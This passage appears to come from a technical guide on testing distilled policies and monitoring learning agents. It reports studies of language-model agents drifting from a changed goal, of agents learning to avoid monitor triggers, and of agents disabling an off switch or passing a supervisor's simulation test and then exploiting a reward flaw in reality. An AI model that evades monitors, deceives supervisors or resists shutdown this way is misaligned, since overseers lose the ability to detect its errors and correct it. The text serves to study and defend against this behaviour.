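The programs in LoCA could learn about the new reward near the exit, but a distilled policy doesn't receive the objective at all. Until someone retrains it, it will fail wherever the best action has changed. A test is therefore useful for finding where the policy fails, how quickly retraining repairs it, and whether the normal checks detect the problem in the meantime.

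Engineers can answer them with a copy of the policy in a simulator:

1. Measure the disagreement between policy and planner under the old objective, in states from the policy's own runs. Measure the planner's noise floor too.
2. Change one term of the planner's objective and leave the policy alone. Recompute any value estimates that the planner learned under the old objective.
3. Confirm that the planner now makes the right choice in a few cases with known answers.
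4. Measure disagreement and regret again, in the same states but under the new objective.
5. Repeat the test with a change that shouldn't affect any decision. This plays the part of the control group in the rat experiment.
6. Let the policy run with its usual spot checks and triggers, and count the decisions it makes before one of them raises an alarm.
7. Relabel a batch of states with the new objective, retrain the policy and measure disagreement on states kept out of training. Repeat with larger batches.

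For the hospital robot, lowering the collision penalty from 20 points to 5 should produce disagreement at the junction during visiting hours but not at night, when left is the better choice under both penalties. Raising the penalty to 25 should not change the better choice at either time, so it makes a good control. If disagreement rises anyway, something other than the objective has changed, such as the planner's settings.

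### The protocol on a small grid

Van Seijen and colleagues used a grid of 25 by 4 squares and a discount factor of 0.97. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that an exit covers the whole of each short end, so only the column matters. Column 1 is one step from the left exit and column 25 is one step from the right exit. A reward n steps away is worth 0.97ⁿ times its full value. If the left exit gives r points and the right exit gives 2, then from column k

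going left is worth r × 0.97ᵏ

going right is worth 2 × 0.97²⁶⁻ᵏ

With r = 4, the planner goes left from columns 1 to 24 and right only from column 25. Suppose a policy has copied these choices perfectly and the engineers then change r:

| New reward at the left exit | Columns where the planner goes right | Disagreement (share of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 4% |
| 4 (no change) | 25 | 0% |
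| 3 | 20 to 25 | 20% |
| 2 | 14 to 25 (column 13 is a tie) | 44% |
| 1 | 2 to 25 | 92% |

Raising the reward to 5 hardly tests the policy, because it makes the existing behavior more worthwhile. A useful test changes the objective enough to reverse many of the planner's choices. Intermediate changes are still informative because they show which choices reverse first.

With r = 1, a policy that starts in column 13 walks to the left exit and earns 0.97¹³ = 0.67 points, when it could have earned 1.35 by going right. But a single step left from column 13 has a regret of only 0.08 points, because the planner could still turn around afterwards. The largest regret anywhere on the grid is 0.11, so a spot check with a threshold of 0.12 points would never raise an alarm, even though the policy loses half its possible score on every trip from the middle. To detect this loss, engineers would have to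 add up regret over whole trips or count how often the policy's actions differ from the planner's.

If engineers check 1 percent of moves and count any difference between the policy and the planner, they will find the first one after an average of 1/(0.01 × 0.92), or about 109 moves. That is only eight or nine trips from the middle of the grid. Triggers based on doubt, novelty or progress would not fire, just as they did not fire for the hospital robot's wrong left turn.

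Suppose the planner searches five steps ahead and then relies on an outdated value estimate from the old objective. From columns 6 to 24, the search doesn't reach the left exit's new reward, and the old estimate still favors going left. The planner therefore goes left, as the policy does, and the spot checks show perfect agreement on 76 of the 92 squares where the policy is wrong. This is why step 2 of the protocol updates the value estimates and step 3 tests the planner.

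How quickly the policy recovers depends on how it generalises. If it stores a separate action for each square, each label corrects only the square it comes from. Disagreement then falls from 92 to about 34 percent after 100 labels from randomly chosen squares, and to about 4.5 percent after 300. A policy that stores only a dividing line between "go left" and "go right" could recover completely from two labels, one in column 1 and one in column 2.

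Relabeling only part of the grid can lower the policy's score even as it reduces disagreement. If engineers relabel columns 1 to 5 in the policy that stores separate actions, disagreement falls from 92 to 76 percent. But a run that starts in column 13 now goes left to column 5, then moves back and forth between columns 5 and 6 without ever reaching an exit. Its score drops from 0.67 points to zero. The half-adapted planners of Wan and colleagues similarly did worse than Sarsa. After retraining, engineers should test complete runs as well as single decisions.

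### Agents that read their objective

A policy can respond to a new objective without retraining if the objective is part of its input. Language-model agents usually receive their goals as written instructions, so a failure to follow a new goal is evidence about the agent rather than just a consequence of its design.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models from 2024 as managers of a simulated stock portfolio. The agent's goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies it invested in, but it was instructed to pursue profit first as a step toward that goal. Once the fund reached a set value, the agent had to return to cutting emissions, which included selling its high-emission stocks. The model's weights did not change, but its context, the text it reads before each action, filled up with examples of buying for profit.

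The experimenters compared each run with a baseline in which the agent pursued only the emissions goal. *Drift through action* is the fall in the share of the available budget that the agent puts into suitable stocks. If the share is 80 percent in the baseline and 60 percent after the switch, the score is 0.2. *Drift through inaction* is the extra share of the final portfolio still in stocks that the agent should have sold.

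Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in any of its 240 runs and only a little through inaction, even after 64 periods and more than 90,000 tokens. Across the models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. A spot check of new purchases alone would have missed this, so the test also needs to check whether an agent undoes what it did under the old objective.

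To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, and drift was mostly much lower. When they instead filled the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of those replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant. The result resembles overtraining in rats, except that the repetition was in the context and didn't change the weights.

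They also ran a simpler experiment in which the instructions never changed but news stories and emails argued for the opposite goal. Drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. Stressing in the instructions that the agent had only one goal reduced drift significantly in every case. This emphasis helped much less when the agent had to switch goals, because following the new goal meant breaking with its earlier actions. The researchers advise against using the test to rank newer models because it is too easy.

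An agent can also be drawn to an object that is no longer useful. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a language-model agent in grids where it had to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always collected the key. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key.

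In another grid, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. Compared with the same grid without a key, it made slightly more optimal moves (76.0 against 74.3 percent) but reached the goal less often (71.4 against 75.5 percent). Judged by agreement rate alone, the key would have seemed harmless. The agent hadn't previously earned rewards for collecting keys, so its tendency to collect this one presumably came from its general training. This makes the experiment a weaker analogue of devaluation than a test that first trains the agent to collect keys.

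### A devaluation experiment for language-model agents

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) designed a test of whether a policy follows a changed objective, but didn't run it. They wanted to compare explanations of compulsive behaviour, but engineers could also use the test to find out what an agent has learned from its rewards.

Two identical copies of an agent learn by trial and error which response to each cue earns a reward. One trains briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenters then make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change or by telling the agents that it has no value now. The agents then respond to the cues again without feedback, so they can't learn from the test.

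If an agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, there are two main explanations, and three measurements could separate them:

| Measurement | Weak knowledge of outcomes | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief or long training | The agent fails after both | The agent fails only after long training |
| Questions about which response earns which outcome | Poor answers | Correct answers |
| Switching off the pathway from cue to response | The agent still fails | The agent passes |

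The last measurement is possible only if researchers can find separate parts of the network for habits and for knowledge of outcomes. Schulz and Scheuber still rely on it most, because a language model may imitate the human behavior described in its training text, which includes many descriptions of habits and the finding that long practice strengthens them. To find out how much of the result the text could explain, they would ask models from other developers to predict it in advance. They would also describe the agent's training history to a copy that hadn't gone through that training. If the copy behaved the same way, researchers couldn't conclude from the experiment that the rewards had produced a habit.

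Telling the agent that the outcome has lost its value tests whether it can follow a written instruction. Changing the reward without telling the agent tests whether it can connect a reward it has seen in one place with a response it learned in another, as LoCA requires. An engineer who plans to change an agent's goals through its instructions needs the first test, while one who plans to change only its reward function needs the second.

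### Passing without planning

An agent can pass a devaluation test without searching. A *successor representation* stores how often each future state is likely to follow from the current one. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it as

M(s, s′) = expected discounted number of future visits to state s′, starting from s

for an agent that keeps following a particular policy. The value of a state is then

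V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in state s′ and the sum covers all states. If a reward changes, the agent can put the new number into the formula and get new values for every state at once. It doesn't have to simulate a route, because it has stored where its routes lead. Rats with such a store could also have passed the experiment of Adams and Dickinson, since only the value of the food had changed.

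The stored predictions become wrong when actions start leading to different places. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues that compared this kind of change with a change in rewards. People learned that one sequence of pictures ended in 10 dollars and another in 1 dollar. The experimenters then swapped the final rewards for some participants and, for others, swapped the connections in the middle so that each sequence led to the other's ending. Participants learned about the change by seeing only the later part of each sequence, then chose between the two starting pictures. A planner should adapt equally well to both changes, while an agent with only stored predictions should adapt only to the new rewards. People adapted to both but did better with the new rewards, which suggests that they used a mixture of planning and stored predictions.

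Stored predictions can fail even after a change of reward if the best route is one the old policy never took. On the grid, the old policy goes left from columns 1 to 24, so its predictions from most columns include no visits to the right exit. When the left reward falls to 1, an agent that compares possible first steps, assuming the old policy takes over afterwards, changes its choice only in column 24 and still disagrees with the planner in 88 percent of squares.

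An agent that has stored predictions for two policies, "always go left" and "always go right", does much better. It multiplies both sets of predictions by the new rewards and follows the policy with the higher value. Its choice matches the planner's in all 100 squares, so disagreement is zero without any search. Carvalho and colleagues report that people seem to reuse old policies in a similar way when a task has new rewards.

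Suppose the engineers put a wall between columns 19 and 20 and update the planner's world model. In columns 2 through 19, the planner now heads for the left exit. The agent's stored predictions still lead it right, into the wall, so disagreement rises from zero to 72 percent.

A good protocol should therefore change the environment as well as the objective. If the hospital robot's policy took the collision penalty as an input, it might respond correctly when the penalty fell from 20 to 5. The engineers would still have to find out what the policy does when builders close the service corridor.

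## How policies can learn to avoid the states that trigger checks

Most of the checks so far treat the policy as fixed. If the policy keeps training while the checks run, they can also change what it learns. Suppose the hospital robot keeps learning from its delivery times. The main corridor takes four minutes, but on half of the trips the trigger fires beside the laundry carts and the planner takes over, which adds two minutes and brings the average to five. A route past the patients' bedrooms takes four and a half minutes, and the trigger almost never fires there. Training for short trips therefore favours the bedroom route, although the main corridor would be quicker without the takeovers.

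A policy can learn to avoid the states that trigger checks without intending to. An *override* replaces the policy's action with another controller's. If trips with fewer overrides earn more reward, training makes the policy more likely to repeat the actions that led to fewer overrides. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. By that definition the training process is an agent, but the trained network usually isn't, because its behaviour stays the same once training stops. A frozen policy therefore can't learn to avoid checks while it is in use, but it can learn to when engineers next retrain it on recorded trips.

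Orseau and Armstrong give a similar example in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes is therefore worth about 0.5 on average, less than sorting them, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The reward function was correct and the person acted sensibly, but the shutdowns changed the task the robot was learning.

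Avoiding overrides can also be what engineers want. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety driver who brakes just before a collision. The car learns little by copying the braking, but drives better if it learns to stay out of such situations. In the same way, the hospital robot could learn to slow down before it reaches the carts, which would reduce the number of alarms. The number also falls in the bad case, where the robot makes the same wide turns in the bedroom corridor and the trigger doesn't detect them.

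### When the executed action isn't the chosen one

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent carries out whatever action its policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* has the usual states, actions, rewards and rules for what happens next, plus a function

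P(a | π, s) = probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π

Without overrides, this is just the policy's own probability, π(a | s). With escalation, it becomes

P(a | π, s) = (1 − q(s)) π(a | s) + q(s) μ(a | s)

where q(s) is the probability that the trigger fires in state s and μ is the planner's choice. If the policy always goes left at a junction, the planner always goes right and the trigger fires 80 percent of the time, the robot goes left on only 20 percent of its visits.

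The function can depend on the whole policy as well as on its action in the current state, so a monitor can test the policy in a simulator before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways training can reduce the effect of overrides. A learning method has an *adversarial state incentive* if it favours policies that move to states where overrides are rarer, such as the bedroom corridor. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it favours policies that avoid an override in the current state, for example by choosing an action just inside the trigger's threshold. Both terms describe which policies the method favours and do not imply intent.

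### Four learning rules on one small task

Which incentives a method has depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Three of the methods that Langlois and Everitt compare keep a table of action values Q(s, a). After each step with reward r and next state s′, they move the old value toward a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a) over all actions a.
- Virtual Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is an action drawn from the policy.
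- Empirical Sarsa uses the same formula, but a′ is the action that the agent actually executes.

The fourth method, *evolution strategies*, tries out many slightly different policies and moves toward those with the highest total reward.

In their test, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. The reward function has an exploitable flaw. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. One choice in ten puts the agent in the setting it didn't choose, so that it experiences both.

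| Method | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Proper behaviour, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

The policies were the same in all 100 training runs. The averages follow from the rules of the task. For example, Q-learning's policy reaches reality nine times in ten and loses 3 points there. Otherwise it earns 1 point in the simulation, so its average is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6.

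Q-learning values the real task at 3, the reward for the best action there, and keeps choosing that task even though the supervisor keeps aborting. Empirical Sarsa values the real task at −3 because the supervisor aborts there, so it chooses the simulation. If it ends up in reality, it still picks the action that exploits the flaw, because it compares actions as if each one would go ahead. Evolution strategies use only the total reward, and they find the one policy that passes the supervisor's test and then exploits the flaw.

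Q-learning earns the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider its behaviour arguably the best for a supervisor, because the repeated aborts make the flaw in the reward obvious. With evolution strategies, the supervisor's record is nearly perfect and the flaw stays hidden.

The same distinction applies to the planners in earlier sections. AlphaGo Zero trains its value estimate on the actual results of games. If a monitor had overridden some moves, those results would include the effects of the overrides, as in Empirical Sarsa. LeCun's trainable critic learns to predict future costs from stored experience. If takeovers used up time or battery, it would predict higher costs in the states where triggers fire. The planner would then avoid those states too, the policy would copy it, and spot checks would find no disagreement.

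### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong asked when an agent can learn from experience that includes interruptions and still learn what it would have learned without them. In their setting, an interruption temporarily replaces the learned policy:

executed policy = θ I(s) × interruption policy + (1 − θ I(s)) × learned policy

I(s) is the probability that situation s calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. An agent is *safely interruptible* if its learned policy approaches the best policy for a world without further interruptions, even as θ rises to 1.

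They show how an agent can fail this test with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action a earns 1 and leads to the second state. There, a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns nothing. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 points and always choosing b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, choosing a is worth at most

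1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.75

An agent that maximises reward with the interruptions included stays in the first state because nobody ever interrupts it there. A safely interruptible agent keeps choosing action a.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa, which learns from the executed action, isn't. Virtual Sarsa, a variant that instead draws the next action in its update from its own policy, is safely interruptible. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

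The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume bounded rewards and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent also has to try every action in every state infinitely often. If interruptions always worked, the agent could never find out what its own action would have done, so θ, the probability that an interruption works, has to start below 1 and rise slowly. One schedule that satisfies the proofs sets θ to 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. Interruptions then fail 10 percent of the time on the hundredth visit and 1 percent on the ten-thousandth. If every visit calls for an interruption, about 199 of the first 10,000 fail.

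Engineers should train this way only in a simulator, because that many failures at the top of a staircase would be unacceptable. The proofs also describe long-run behavior for a learner that keeps a separate table entry for each state and action. A neural network shares its weights between states, so the guarantee doesn't carry over automatically. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method can easily be made safely interruptible. One of the uncertain cases they named was policy search, which includes evolution strategies.

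### Penalising actions that the monitor overrides

Some researchers deliberately make overrides part of the training signal. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, override an action a when

risk(s, a) − risk(s, backup) > η

where each risk is an estimate of how likely the agent is to end up in an unsafe state, and η is a threshold. Because the rule compares the action with a backup controller, it leaves the policy alone in states where the backup would be no safer. After an override, the backup takes over, but the training data show the episode as ending there with a penalty.

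Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy for this penalised task never triggers the rule, provided that every state has at least one action that doesn't trigger it. If some state has no such action, the best policy may still trigger the rule when the reward outweighs the discounted penalty. In their counterexample, moving to a certain state earns 1 point, but the monitor overrides every action there, and the alternative earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 1 point, moving there is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points, so the best policy moves. A penalty of 2 lowers the total to −0.8, so it doesn't move. But if the override comes ten steps after the move instead of one, moving is worth 1 − 0.9¹⁰ × 2 = 0.3 points, and the best policy moves again.

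Their experiments show how much this condition can matter. A simulated running robot earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a certain range of heights. One trigger predicted a single step ahead, and another used a planner that looked 16 steps ahead. With the one-step trigger, the robot never left the allowed range during training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the trigger. The policy trained with the planner-based trigger was consistently safe on its own.

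The one-step trigger probably fired in some states where no acceptable action was left. With it, the policy learned to be safe only when the penalty was fairly large, while any penalty above zero was enough with the planner. Larger penalties made the policies safer but slower. The planner-based runs took 24 hours each on 64-core servers. An engineer who saw only the training record would have preferred the one-step trigger, so a policy needs to be tested in a simulator with its overrides switched off before anyone trusts its record.

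A penalty can also keep the policy away from good actions. In the analysis by Wagener and colleagues, the reward lost this way is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the monitor would override the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and a probability of 1 percent, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

### Overrides as the only reward

Luo and colleagues trained policies using only expert overrides as the reward signal. The reward is −1 for the step just before an expert steps in and 0 for every other step. In their simulations, the overrides were a noisy measure of regret, because the expert stepped in with a probability of about 95 percent when its action scored clearly higher than the policy's on a reference value estimate, and about 5 percent otherwise.

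The table shows results with the weakest expert in each task. A score of 100 matches a reference expert, except in the pen task, where the score is the percentage of successes. HG-DAgger is a variant of DAgger in which the policy copies the expert's corrections.

| Task | Expert's level | RLIF, regret-based overrides | RLIF, random overrides | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
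| Walking robot | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopping robot | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

The policies became far better than the experts who corrected them, because an expert can recognise a poor action without being able to perform a good one. In the pen task, the experts overrode a smaller share of steps as the success rate rose. With a person supervising a real robot arm, the method learned to fit a peg into a tight hole after about 20 minutes of training, succeeding in all 20 trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95 percent of trials.

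This kind of avoidance is useful, but it depends on how well the trigger judges regret. When Luo and colleagues gave the walking robot's weak expert a worse reference value estimate, the policy's score fell from 102.9 to 66.8, and to 33.6 with the worst estimate. All three policies had trained to avoid overrides, but this produced much worse walking when the trigger misjudged regret.

Even an accurate trigger misses errors below its threshold. In one analysis, if the trigger ignores regret up to δ and the policy differs from the expert in a share ε of states, the policy can fall short of the expert by δε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a threshold of 0.01 points, γ = 0.99 and disagreement in every state, the shortfall can reach 1 point.

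### Retraining only where the trigger fires

Training on states that trigger checks can hide errors even when overrides don't affect reward. HG-DAgger collects new labels only where the expert steps in. If engineers relabel only the states that trigger a check, the policy improves there, but its errors elsewhere remain.

Suppose the hospital robot makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions. The trigger catches the 600 that occur beside laundry carts and misses the 400 that occur elsewhere. Each round of relabeling and retraining removes 90 percent of the errors beside the carts and changes nothing else.

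| | Alarms | Actual errors | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 600 | 1,000 | 60% |
| After one round | 60 | 460 | 13% |
| After two rounds | 6 | 406 | 1.5% |

Alarms have fallen by 99 percent and errors by 59 percent. The policy has improved, but the trigger now misses almost every remaining error. He and colleagues measured a similar difference with their walking robot. Retraining nearly eliminated the failures that testers already knew about, but a new search still found 105 failures.

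The remedy is to relabel a random sample of the states in which the trigger did not fire. In this example, 1,000 such states would contain about four errors, and if the planner can detect them, the chance of finding at least one is about 98 percent.

### Keeping checks out of the reward

A check that only records its result can't change the reward for that trip, but it can't prevent harm either. When a check intervenes, engineers can correct the reward. In the opening example, they could subtract the planner's two minutes from the recorded delivery time, so that the main corridor counts as four minutes again and the bedroom route no longer earns more reward.

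Orseau and Armstrong mention an earlier proposal along these lines, in which the agent receives a compensating reward for each interruption. The right amount is hard to set. If the robot's correction is less than one minute, the bedroom route still looks quicker. If it is three minutes, trips with takeovers look faster than trips without them, so training favours driving badly beside the carts.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted experience is also likely to bias what the agent learns. Deleting every trip with an override, though seemingly simpler, would leave only the trips down the main corridor that went smoothly, so the training data would contain no examples of trouble with the carts.

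Keeping overrides out of training also loses the signal that worked so well for Luo and colleagues. A reasonable compromise is to use one trigger for training and another for monitoring, much as researchers keep test questions out of training data. The second trigger should use different sensors or a different method. Otherwise, the policy may learn to avoid setting off either one.

### What it costs to ignore overrides

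Engineers can instead choose a learning rule such as Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa. This approach has the strongest theoretical support, but the experiments supporting it are small. Langlois and Everitt ran two more tests on grids, with 15 training runs each. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random.

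| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

A training method that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage that changes the policy's actions. A hospital robot trained this way might not learn to avoid a wet floor that makes its wheels slip. As a partial solution, Langlois and Everitt suggest recording the action the policy chose before the slip, so that the method treats slipping as part of the environment and the policy learns to avoid it. For a planner's override, the software should record the executed action instead. This works only when the change depends on what the policy does in the current state, and engineers have to decide in advance which action to record for each kind of change.

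Near the end of training, Virtual Sarsa also became more likely to disable the switch. Langlois and Everitt think this probably happened because the fixed learning rate made training unstable. Their proof requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, so it doesn't cover training with a fixed one.

Ignoring overrides also means that the policy keeps outputting the action that the monitor rejects, so the robot would need a takeover on half of its trips down the main corridor for as long as it used the same policy. Relabeling the states where this happens with the planner's actions can correct the policy without including takeovers in the reward.

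### Random checks and changes of route

A trigger is avoidable because it fires more often in some states than in others. If every decision has the same chance of a check, changing routes doesn't make any single decision less likely to be checked. Random checks also create much less incentive to change routes. If they led to a two-minute takeover on 1 percent of trips, they would add an average of 0.02 minutes to a trip through the main corridor, which is far less than its half-minute advantage over the bedroom route. The drawback is that random checks need many searches to find a rare fault.

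Engineers shouldn't penalise the policy merely for being checked. In the RLIF experiments, the walking robot scored 19.1 when it was penalised for random overrides, compared with 102.9 when overrides depended on regret. If a check affects the reward at all, it should do so only when the planner finds real regret. Even then, training can favour states where the planner makes the same mistakes as the policy.

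Monitoring which states the policy visits can reveal avoidance with hardly any computation. Suppose the robot originally makes 80 percent of its trips by the main corridor, where half of them set off an alarm, and the rest past the bedrooms, where 2 percent do. After further training, the overall alarm rate falls from 40.4 to 16.4 percent. That could happen in two very different ways:

| | Trips by main corridor | Alarm rate there | Alarm rate by bedrooms | Overall alarm rate |
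|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 50% | 2% | 40.4% |
| Better driving | 80% | 20% | 2% | 16.4% |
| Change of route | 30% | 50% | 2% | 16.4% |

Engineers can distinguish better driving from a change of route by applying the new alarm rate for each corridor to the old mix of trips. The result is still 16.4 percent if the robot drives better, but 40.4 percent, the same as before training, if it changed its route. This works only if they divide the states in a way that separates the corridors. A robot that avoided alarms by crossing the same corridor at a different hour would look like a better driver unless the engineers also recorded the time.

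The robot's routes can change for innocent reasons, such as building work or a new ward. So when the mix of trips changes, engineers should run extra random checks in the places the robot now visits more often, and ask the staff there what has changed.
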